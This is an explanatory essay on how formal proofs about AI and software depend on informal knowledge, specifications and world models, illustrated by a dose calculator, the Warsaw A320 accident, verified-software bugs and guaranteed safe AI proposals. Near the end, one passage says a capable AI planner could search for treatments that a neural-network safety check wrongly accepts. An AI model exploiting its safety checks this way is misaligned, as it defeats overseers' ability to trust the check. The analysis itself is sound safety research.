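# Extending formal guarantees to informal knowledge about AI systems

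## What does a formal guarantee say, and what is informal knowledge?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof, checkable by machine, that a model of a system satisfies a precisely written property. Engineers have produced such proofs for compilers, operating systems and hardware. Interest in using them for AI has grown as AI systems have learned to write software and proofs. For example, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that is building an open-source toolkit for producing verified software and models with AI agents.

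Most of what people want to know about an AI system is informal. They ask in ordinary language whether an assistant is honest or whether its advice will hurt someone, and the answers depend on people and circumstances outside the program. A claim is informal if nobody has yet specified, in a formal language, the conditions under which it is true. Informal knowledge is what people use to make or judge such claims.

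### Languages, models and proofs

A formal language has a syntax, which determines which strings of symbols are sentences, and a semantics, which maps those sentences to mathematical objects. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures and the case for formal verification, defines these terms similarly in its glossary. A specification states, in such a language, the property a system must have. A model is a mathematical description of the system. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. If the property concerns the system's effects on its surroundings, the proof needs a world model as well as the model of the system, to describe how outputs lead to those effects.

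People now write such proofs with a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Coq in which the user states definitions and theorems and builds the proofs interactively. A small program inside it, the kernel, checks every step. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, explain why the rest of the software needs no trust: if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. What comes out has this general form:

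**Given axioms A and assumptions D, model M satisfies specification S.**

The conclusion of a guarantee may also be a number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on equipping AI systems with guarantees, accepts a sound upper bound on the probability that a system violates its specification. This bound also holds relative to the world model.

The assumptions behind a formal guarantee are easy to overlook. Avigad and colleagues verified part of a system that certifies, on a blockchain, that a program has run to completion. They chose not to model some of the surrounding code, such as the mechanism that gathers messages from the various components, and instead assumed that it was correct. Their theorem's guarantee therefore depends on that code being correct. An assumption about the world outside the computer is called a domain assumption,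 and the proof uses it without establishing it.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Part of it is the proof assistant itself, where *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) distinguishes between trust in a theory (the mathematical foundations) and trust in the code that implements it. Both need some care. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) records several critical bugs involving Coq's kernel. A recent algebra formalisation, *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), depends on the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and on four more. Two of the four are needed because large computations ran outside the kernel, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

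Independent checkers can reduce doubts about a kernel, but they cannot help if the specification is wrong. Avigad and colleagues give a simple example. If a library's definition of multiplication described some other operation, the kernel would accept a proof that *mul x y* equals *mul y x*, but the proof would not establish that multiplication is commutative.

### A dose calculator

Alteplase is a drug that dissolves blood clots. For acute ischaemic stroke, Genentech's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* sets the dose at 0.9 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a total of 90 mg. A calculator that follows this rule takes a weight *w* and returns the smaller of 0.9 × *w* and 90. In Lean the definition and the guarantee are short:

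```
def dose (w : ℚ) : ℚ := min (9/10 * w) 90

theorem dose_le_limit (w : ℚ) : dose w ≤ 90 := by
  unfold dose; exact min_le_right _ _
```

The theorem is that the result is at most 90 for every rational number *w*. Its proof uses one library fact, that the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the second. The theorem covers every weight, including negative weights and weights nobody has tried, which no amount of testing could do.

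The theorem does not establish that *w* is a weight or that it is measured in kilograms. It also does not establish that 90 mg is the right limit for this patient, since the label allows up to 100 mg for a heart attack, and a stroke patient with active internal bleeding should have none. Someone has to prove or assume that the hospital's software computes the same function as the Lean definition. The theorem also does not guarantee that nobody will be harmed.

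Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 event reports from Pennsylvania and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them. In one, a physician entered a patient's weight as 160 kilograms instead of 160 pounds. For 160 kilograms, the stroke rule gives 144 mg, which the cap reduces to 90 mg. The pharmacy's order was for a total of 90 mg, with 9 mg as a first injection and 81 mg by infusion. Bailey and colleagues do not name the illness, but these figures fit the stroke rule. The order met the limit that the theorem guarantees, but the correct total was 65.4 mg. Staff noticed the error about 50 minutes into the infusion, when the patient had received about 15.6 mg too much. The patient later haemorrhaged and needed intubation and a chest tube.

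A check on the range of weights would probably have missed the error, because some adults weigh 160 kg. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a related difficulty in setting alerts for very low and very high weights in a paediatric ordering system. Many of the patients really were that light or that heavy, and staff who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

### Four kinds of informal knowledge

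Suppose the calculator is now part of an AI assistant that answers clinicians' questions, and the developer claims that *this assistant never gives harmful dosing advice*. The theorem about the 90 mg limit is relevant to that claim but is far from enough to establish it. The developer would also need at least four other kinds of knowledge.

Some informal knowledge concerns what words mean. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because in borderline cases people disagree about whether someone has suffered it. Specialists haven't settled even the narrower notion of a dosing error. *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care* put 15 principles to a panel of experts to find out where they agreed. The panel rated two as definite errors, one of them giving too little of a possibly life-saving drug. For seven others, including dosing above the recommended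 maximum, the panel agreed that the case "may or may not be a dosing error". The calculator's specification therefore rules out doses that these experts would not always call errors. It also allows underdosing, so a calculator that returned zero for every patient would satisfy it.

A second issue is that some informal knowledge is empirical. People learned from trials that 0.9 mg per kilogram is a sensible dose, and Genentech reports that a dose-finding study suggested more bleeding inside the skull above that level. No axiom implies that this dose is sensible, and new evidence could change that conclusion.

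Another kind of informal knowledge is tacit skill, what a competent person does without being able to state the rule. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, an emergency nurse weighed a patient twice at 62 kg, and the ward later recorded 72.2 kg. When she heard about the discrepancy, she weighed herself and found that the scale was off by 10 kg. Clinicians often catch a mix-up of pounds and kilograms in a similar way, because the recorded weight does not fit the patient they know, but an article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns against relying on such vigilance. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), an early critique of program verification, pointed out that the existence of a tacit skill does not ensure that anyone can model it explicitly.

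Value judgements remain even when the facts are agreed. In the two stroke trials on the alteplase label, 8.0% of patients on the drug had symptomatic bleeding inside the skull, against 1.3% on placebo. Within 90 days, 17.3% of patients on the drug and 20.5% on placebo had died, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether it is harmful to advise giving the drug depends on how much risk of bleeding is worth taking for the chance of a better recovery, and someone has to decide that. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that AI systems in general require such judgements, and hold that people should ideally set the criteria for acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

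Each of the four kinds of knowledge would have to enter a guarantee at a different point. Meanings become definitions in the specification, and value judgements become its thresholds, such as a maximum probability of haemorrhage. Facts go into the world model or the domain assumptions. Tacit skill has no obvious place until someone puts it into words or trains a system to imitate it. In practice, the kinds are mixed. Genentech's list of conditions that raise the risk of bleeding ends with any other condition in which bleeding would be "particularly difficult to manage because of its location", and a doctor needs all four kinds to apply that clause.

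### Faithfulness and model adequacy

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the right one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical-device software, as Medical Device Network quotes it, describes validation as confirming that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". A formal proof is a very strong form of verification. Validation involves two relations that need separate attention.

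A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal statement it is meant to express. Smith's example is a program that factors a number *C*, with the specification that it return *A* and *B* such that *A × B = C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and the proof of its correctness is valid. If its author then rules out 1 as a factor, the next version may return −1 and −14. *claimcheck* (2026) gives a similar example of a sorting program whose specification requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. The verifier cannot detect such a mismatch because it receives only the specification, not the English request. The danger is the same whether a person or a machine translated the request.

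Model adequacy means that a world model describes the real system and its surroundings well enough for the claim at issue. The definition includes "well enough" because every model leaves things out. Smith observed that a model of drug absorption would rightly include the patient's weight and ignore their taste in music.

The alteplase case shows that these relations can fail separately. The specification "at most 90 mg" does not faithfully express "no overdose", because 90 mg is too much for a patient of 73 kg. Suppose the developer also requires that the dose never exceed 0.9 × *w*. The calculator satisfies the new specification too. The patient still receives too much because the *w* in the model is not the patient's weight in kilograms, a fault that better wording does not fix.

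Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, draw nearly the same division for software written by AI agents. The requirement gap is the difference between the recorded requirements and what stakeholders want, and the model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. They also describe an evaluation gap, which occurs when a program passes its test suite but violates its requirements. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two. The requirement gap covers somewhat more than failures of faithfulness, because a formal statement can match a written sentence exactly while the sentence misses what people wanted. This can happen because, as Krentsel and colleagues argue, people can often judge a particular behaviour more readily than they can state the general rule.

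A further proof alone cannot establish faithfulness or adequacy, because a proof connects formal statements only with one another. Faithfulness relates a formal statement to an English sentence, and adequacy relates a formal model to a hospital. A developer can enlarge the model to include the scale and the data-entry form, and prove more, but the proof still won't show that the enlarged model matches the hospital. Likewise, a proof that two specifications are equivalent doesn't show that the second one matches the English. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) quotes a passage in which the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks anyone who offers a precise definition of a vague, intuitive notion, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Enlarging the model may still be worth doing, because it is much easier to check whether a scale is accurate than whether advice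 is harmful.

### Why this is not Gödel's limit or Rice's

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system whose axioms a machine could list, and which contains enough arithmetic, has sentences it can neither prove nor refute. He also proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. This affects proof assistants, several of which are based on higher-order logic. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that building a model of higher-order logic inside that same logic should require an additional axiom. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

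Both results concern what people can prove or compute within formal systems, but neither prevents us from verifying the dose calculator. If it accepts weights from 0 to 500 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, it has 5,001 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Whether its outputs stay within a limit is therefore decidable, but checking this doesn't stop the physician from typing 160 for a patient who weighs 160 pounds.

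Even an oracle that correctly answered any question written in Lean would settle only the question as written. To ask it whether the assistant ever gives harmful dosing advice, somebody would first have to define harm and advice in Lean and describe the patients there. The oracle's answer would not show whether the definitions captured what the developer's claim meant, or whether the description fitted the patients on the ward. If the definitions and description were perfect, Gödel's and Rice's limits would still apply to whatever people then tried to prove.

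## Why does a proof about a model not settle a claim about the world?

People use most computer systems for their effects on the world outside the computer. A hospital wants its patients to receive the right dose, and an airline wants its aircraft to stop before the end of the runway. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a proof about a program can support claims about such effects, and what support must come from elsewhere.

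### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier, which then turns by itself and lets the visitor in. A small computer locks and unlocks the barrier. It can detect coins and pushes, but it cannot detect that someone has entered. The zoo's first requirement is that there are never more entries than payments.

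A programmer can't implement this requirement as it stands, because it mentions entries. The programmer needs a specification, which describes only what the computer should do at its connections to the turnstile. Facts about the turnstile make it possible to get from the requirement to a specification. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the computer can limit pushes by locking the barrier whenever the number of pushes has reached the number of coins. The argument is then short:

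- entries ≤ pushes, because of how the turnstile works
- pushes ≤ coins, because of how the computer controls the lock
- therefore entries ≤ coins

It also needs the lock to act before the next visitor can push, which is a further fact about locks and visitors.

The argument is valid for every sequence of coins and pushes, but a visitor who climbs over the barrier enters without pushing and so still gets in free. No observation at the zoo could show that the arithmetic was wrong, but Jackson and Zave note that observation could show their description of the turnstile to be false, for example if someone managed to push twice in a row.

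The general form of the account is:

**W, S ⊢ R**

W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for "environment" where later authors write W. He insists that the relationship is an entailment and not just an implication. The implication "if W and S, then R" might be true only because of some unwritten fact about the world. With an entailment, everything the argument relies on has to appear in W, where somebody can check it.

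*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) adds the program P and the machine M that runs it, which together should entail the specification S. A proof assistant can check that M and P entail S, and that S and the domain knowledge W entail the requirements R. But it takes W and M as premises, and the evidence for them comes from measurement, inspection and experience. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave sums up the framework she and Jackson reached in 1997 by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

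W has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is in use. Jackson warns that a new system may change its surroundings in ways that are hard to predict, especially where traffic patterns or human habits are involved. For example, the designers of the dose calculator from the previous section might assume that nurses will notice implausible weights. That assumption may become false if nurses start to rely on the calculator.

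Saying what the terms in W refer to is also difficult. To address this, Jackson gives each basic term a designation, an informal rule for recognising what the term denotes. Some ordinary words do not allow a reliable rule. Airline staff talk about flights all the time, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson therefore builds his descriptions from landings and take-offs, which people can recognise more reliably, and defines other terms from these. Even a good rule will leave some hard cases. He concludes that a claim that a system meets its requirements can't be more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the things they stand for, however careful the reasoning.

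A definition can also hide an assumption. Jackson describes a warehouse system that defines the expected stock as the sum of all recorded deliveries and withdrawals. Theorems about expected stock follow from the definition, but treating expected stock as the number of items on the shelves assumes that there is no theft. A similar confusion contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down exactly what "shut" referred to.

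Computers cause less of this kind of trouble because engineers build them to match their formal descriptions. Jackson observes that people may disagree about whether one car hit another, but a keyboard's circuits leave no doubt about which key someone pressed.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

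Pilots slow an A320 after touchdown mainly with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and thrust reversers, which direct engine exhaust forwards. Reversers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 one deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died in the crash. Designers therefore want reverse thrust to be available only on the runway, so the software has to infer from sensors whether the aircraft is on the ground.

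Jackson used the Warsaw accident to illustrate his entailment. In his version, the software used pulses from the turning wheels to determine whether the aircraft was on the runway. The wheels slid on a film of water without turning properly, so the software kept reverse thrust disabled.

The official findings differ on the sensors. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers were compressed on both main landing gears. Wheel speed did not matter for them. It did matter for the spoilers, which could extend either when both shock absorbers were compressed or when the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. Jackson's analysis survives the correction if one changes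 the sensor:

| Term | Statement | During the delay |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway | False |
| W | Both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway | False |
| S | Reverse thrust is available exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed | True |

The delay lasted about nine seconds. Air traffic control had passed on reports of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so the right main gear touched first, 770 m along the runway. The recorder registered contact on the left gear only at 1,525 m, with 1,275 m of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers then deployed within a few seconds, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft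 reached the end of the runway at 72 knots.

The explanation for the uncompressed shock absorbers lies in the physics of the landing. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still producing 49.5 tonnes of lift, which left 9.3 tonnes of weight on the landing gear. It takes about 6.3 tonnes to compress one shock absorber and therefore 12.6 tonnes to compress both. Even with its wings level, by Leyman's estimate, the aircraft would have had to slow to about 143 knots before both were compressed. The spoilers would have removed much of the lift and put more weight on the gear, but one of the conditions for extending them was that the weight was already there. Their other condition failed too, Leyman argues, because aquaplaning kept the wheels from reaching the required speed. (Leyman gives wheel speed as an alternative condition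 for the reversers as well, contrary to the commission's account.)

A machine-checked proof that the software implemented S would have been valid throughout those nine seconds. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* recommends a notation that makes this kind of gap easier to see. Whenever a system's internal value represents a condition in its environment, the engineer should write one variable for the condition and another for the sensed value. "Touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" are then separate terms, and any claim that they are equal becomes a visible assumption.

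Someone could defend W by redefining "on the runway" as "with enough weight on both main gears to compress the shock absorbers". W would then be true by definition, and R would have held during the whole delay, but the pilots would still have had no reverse thrust while the aircraft travelled 755 m along the ground. The new definition moves the fault from the world model to the requirement, which no longer expresses what the pilots needed. This reference calls the first kind of fault a failure of model adequacy and the second a failure of faithfulness.

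The false assumption was one of several causes. The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and added that design features of the aircraft and gaps in its operating manual had affected what the crew did. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. Leyman calculated the stopping distance with one factor changed at a time and found that either of two changes would have stopped the aircraft just before the end of the 2,800 m runway. It would have stopped at 2,745 m without the delay in braking, and at 2,700 m with its speed reduced to 20 knots above the reference speed.

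The commission recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the software's conditions. Such an override would reduce the system's reliance on W but add the assumption that pilots under pressure can tell when it is safe to use.

### The argument over program verification, 1979 to 1989

Computer scientists had argued about the value of such proofs for more than a decade before the accident. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the hope that verification would do for programs what proof does for mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues and use the result, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody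 would read them. They also doubted that methods that worked on textbook algorithms would ever extend to compilers and operating systems.

Both arguments look weaker now. With a proof assistant, people can trust a proof that nobody has read, and researchers have since verified a C compiler and an operating-system kernel. But people still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement, and the social process that De Millo and colleagues described matters as much there as before. They also argued that the step from a requirement to a specification is informal, and that is still true.

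Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* moved the argument from proofs to models. It opens with an incident in October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the rising moon. A program that met its specification could have given the same warning if whoever wrote the specification had not thought of the moon. Smith's broader point is that a computer is built around a model but acts on the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how sentences relate to models, he argued, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

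This explains why a proof can't establish W, but it doesn't make every W equally doubtful. Physicists and engineers also lack a general theory of how models relate to the world, yet they test particular models well enough to build bridges. Smith's argument is strongest for something like an early warning system, whose designers can't rehearse the event it is meant to detect and so must rely on a model that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions.

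The philosopher James Fetzer applied similar reasoning to the computer itself. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he distinguished programs as abstract objects from programs as causes of events in physical machines. Suppose a program sets *x* to 2. On an abstract machine, *x* then equals 2 by the definition of assignment, but on a physical machine the same statement is a prediction about voltages in a memory chip, and a fault in the chip can make it false. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee the performance of a physical system, even in principle.

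Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, signed a letter to the journal that called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They complained that Fetzer had refuted a claim that researchers in the field did not make, since they already knew that a proof concerns a model of the machine. In 1989, the logician Jon Barwise wrote that the dispute raised a real issue, and he called the error of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models the "fallacy of identification".

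Fetzer was right about the logic, because M, which covers the physical computer, is a premise of the entailment. His critics were right that this is a poor reason to give up verification. Hardware faults are rare compared with programming errors, and manufacturers test chips in enormous numbers. Fetzer's argument applies equally to a pocket calculator, which people trust for good reasons. How much to trust a premise depends on the evidence for it.

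Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, accepted that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he described the specification as a firewall between two problems. The "correctness problem" is how to design something that meets the specification, and mathematics can solve it. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a design that meets the specification is what people want, which calls for psychology and experiment. The separation lets programmers work without reopening that second question.

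The Warsaw case does not fit neatly into this division. Whether landing gear compresses under a fast aircraft is a question of aeronautics, not of the program or of what anyone would like. Dijkstra's pleasantness problem has to include both such facts and people's preferences, although different experts would have to settle them. Jackson and Zave's framework is more useful here because it has a separate term for such facts.

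### Faults found in verified software

Jackson argues in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that some software failures occur because a program doesn't satisfy its formal specification, but most probably have other causes. Verified software lets researchers study those other causes separately, because the proof should already have eliminated most departures from the specification.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that each run on several computers exchanging messages and came with machine-checked proofs. By reviewing and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the file system and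 other software. The proofs assumed this code behaved in ways it didn't, so W failed. Three bugs were in the specifications. The other two were in the verification tools, which are part of the trusted base. One of these bugs could make the tools report success after the prover had crashed.

The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such errors are common in unverified distributed systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search could have missed something. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the entailment. The bugs were also easy to find once somebody knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues' testing toolkit, aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, could detect 13 of the 16.

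CompCert, a C compiler written by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a proof in Coq that a compiled program behaves as the source program allows. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, including CompCert.

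Some of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. Others arose because its model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist on the real processor. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into machine code, rejected such numbers, as CompCert's developers had expected, so a check outside the proof limited the harm from the inadequate model. Yang and colleagues found no errors in the verified middle part of the compiler, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested for which they could not find wrong output.

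A proof can also establish less than people think even when its assumptions hold. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) used a formal logic to prove that this exchange keeps the key secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) later showed how to read traffic on WPA2 networks.

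The attacker blocks the last message of the handshake, so the access point sends the third one again. On receiving it, the device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter it uses to encrypt packets. The encryption is safe only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. Once values repeat, the attacker can often work out what the packets contain. The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone, so the attack violates neither of the properties in the proof. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key, so checking it again would not have revealed the problem. In terms of the entailment, R was too weak, because private communication requires more than a secret key.

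### What a proof removes

Since R follows from W and S, R can fail only when W or S does. This gives a simple bound on the probability of failure:

**P(R fails) ≤ P(W fails) + P(S fails)**

A proof that the program meets S makes the last term very small, leaving only doubts about the trusted base and the hardware. How much this helps depends on the other term. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unverified program violates S and a 0.01% chance that the domain assumptions are false. The proof then lowers the bound from 1.01% to about 0.01%, roughly a hundredfold. If the two figures are swapped, the bound falls only from 1.01% to 1%. The calculation assumes that R is the right requirement, which was not true for WPA2.

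The operating-system kernel seL4 resembles the favourable case. A kernel controls which programs can use the processor, the memory and the devices, so an error in it can compromise everything else on the computer. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proves that about 8,700 lines of C implement a formal description of what the kernel should do. Under the proof's assumptions, the C code therefore never crashes or reads memory through an invalid pointer, whatever input it receives. Such errors are among the most common sources of security holes in ordinary kernels.

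The project publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The hardware must work as its manual describes. The small amount of hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the handling of the processor's caches must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy, or other hardware must restrain them. The original proof also assumed that the C compiler was correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed that assumption for one family of processors by proving that the compiled code matches the C. Assumptions about software can often be proved in this way, because a compiled program is already a formal object. Engineers may replace the assumption about hardware with more detailed assumptions about circuits, but they can't eliminate it completely.

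The list also shows what the proofs don't cover. seL4's confidentiality proof shows that one program can't read another's data without permission, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to extract data from most modern processors. Someone who had read the list would have known that the proof gave no protection against such leaks, unlike someone who had heard only that seL4 was "proved secure".

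The US defence research agency DARPA tried this approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Teams rebuilt parts of the software with seL4 and programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and proved that components could communicate only through approved channels. Before the changes, professional attackers could take over the vehicles without much difficulty. DARPA later gave attackers control of one non-critical part of the helicopter's computer and six weeks to get further. They could crash that part but could not break out of it or disturb the flight.

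Six weeks of failed attacks are not a proof, but they are the right kind of evidence, because the attackers were free to look for false assumptions, such as a hardware quirk or an overlooked connection, as well as programming errors. The result shows only that intruders could not get from one component to another, not how the helicopter would respond to a false GPS signal or a bad order from its operator.

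HACMS and seL4 succeeded largely because their requirements depend mostly on the computer itself. Isolation between programs depends on memory, processors and a few kinds of device. Engineers have manuals and tests for these, and the same computer design behaves in much the same way wherever it is installed. A claim that an AI assistant never gives harmful dosing advice would need a description of the world, W, that covers patients, scales, drug interactions and how tired clinicians read an answer. Even if developers proved as much about the assistant's software as Klein and colleagues proved about seL4, most of the uncertainty in the claim would remain.

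## How do proposals for guaranteed safe AI treat claims that are hard to formalise?

Like the claim about dosing advice, many of the claims people most want to make about advanced AI concern what happens to people, so a proof would need a description of people and their surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues allow formal guarantees for such claims. In their framework, called guaranteed safe AI, developers would build a mathematical model of whatever the claim depends on, including what they are unsure about.

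### A guarantee in three parts

The framework consists of a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

In mathematical terms, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that turns all the system's past observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, for example the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

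The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning no single probability is justified. Suppose doctors know only that between 2% and 10% of patients with a rare condition bleed after taking a drug. The model can include the whole range, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds even at 10%.

The world model corresponds to W in Jackson and Zave's entailment. The safety specification corresponds to their requirement R, because it can mention outcomes in the world, while what Jackson and Zave called a "specification" covered only what a computer does at its connections to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

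How hard it is to write a formal specification and world model depends on the task. One example from these proposals is an AI system that translates programs from one language to another. The specification is mainly that the two programs behave the same way, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, and its world model has to cover the human body and the environmental causes of disease. Nobody has written the medical agent's specification or world model in a formal language.

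### Where informal knowledge enters

Dalrymple and colleagues rate possible world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is. The last column below shows where informal knowledge enters at each level.

| Level | World model | Where informal knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | In unstated assumptions behind the training data and design |
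| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | In the training data |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models | In tests of whether it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-generated | In a full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | In measurements of the starting conditions |
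| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Only in the specification |

A similar scale for safety specifications runs from 0 to 7:

| Level | Safety specification | Where informal knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nowhere |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges | In the judges' intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | In the text and the AI's reading of it |
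| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | In the choice of rules |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | In the data that trained the networks |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | In the audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | In the writing of the rules |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | In the encoding |

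Developers can mix levels within one system, using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. A third scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how many of the possible cases it has not yet covered.

At level 2 of the specification scale, a hospital could write "never recommend this drug to a patient who is bleeding dangerously" and have a language model judge each recommendation. A developer might then prove that no recommendation reaches a clinician without the language model's approval. The proof would cover how messages move through the software, but only tests and experience can show whether the language model applies "dangerously" as a doctor would.

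At Level 4, the rule would become a logical formula: if *Bleeding(p)* is true of patient *p*, the system does not recommend the drug to *p*. *Bleeding* is a neural network that reads the patient's scans and notes. In the proof, a patient counts as bleeding exactly when the network outputs "yes". This makes faithfulness easier to check, because it now depends on one component, whose outputs the hospital can compare with radiologists' opinions. But a good score on ordinary patients may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for a concept like harm can match people's judgements in normal situations and fail once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A capable planner that searches for treatments the network will accept may find cases where the network is wrong.

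Experts become involved at level 3 of the world-model scale. Pharmacologists, for example, might review a diagram of how dose, weight, kidney function and bleeding affect one another, and notice that it omits an interaction with another drug. This is a good use of tacit skill, but the audit is a reason to believe one of the proof's premises rather than a step in the proof.

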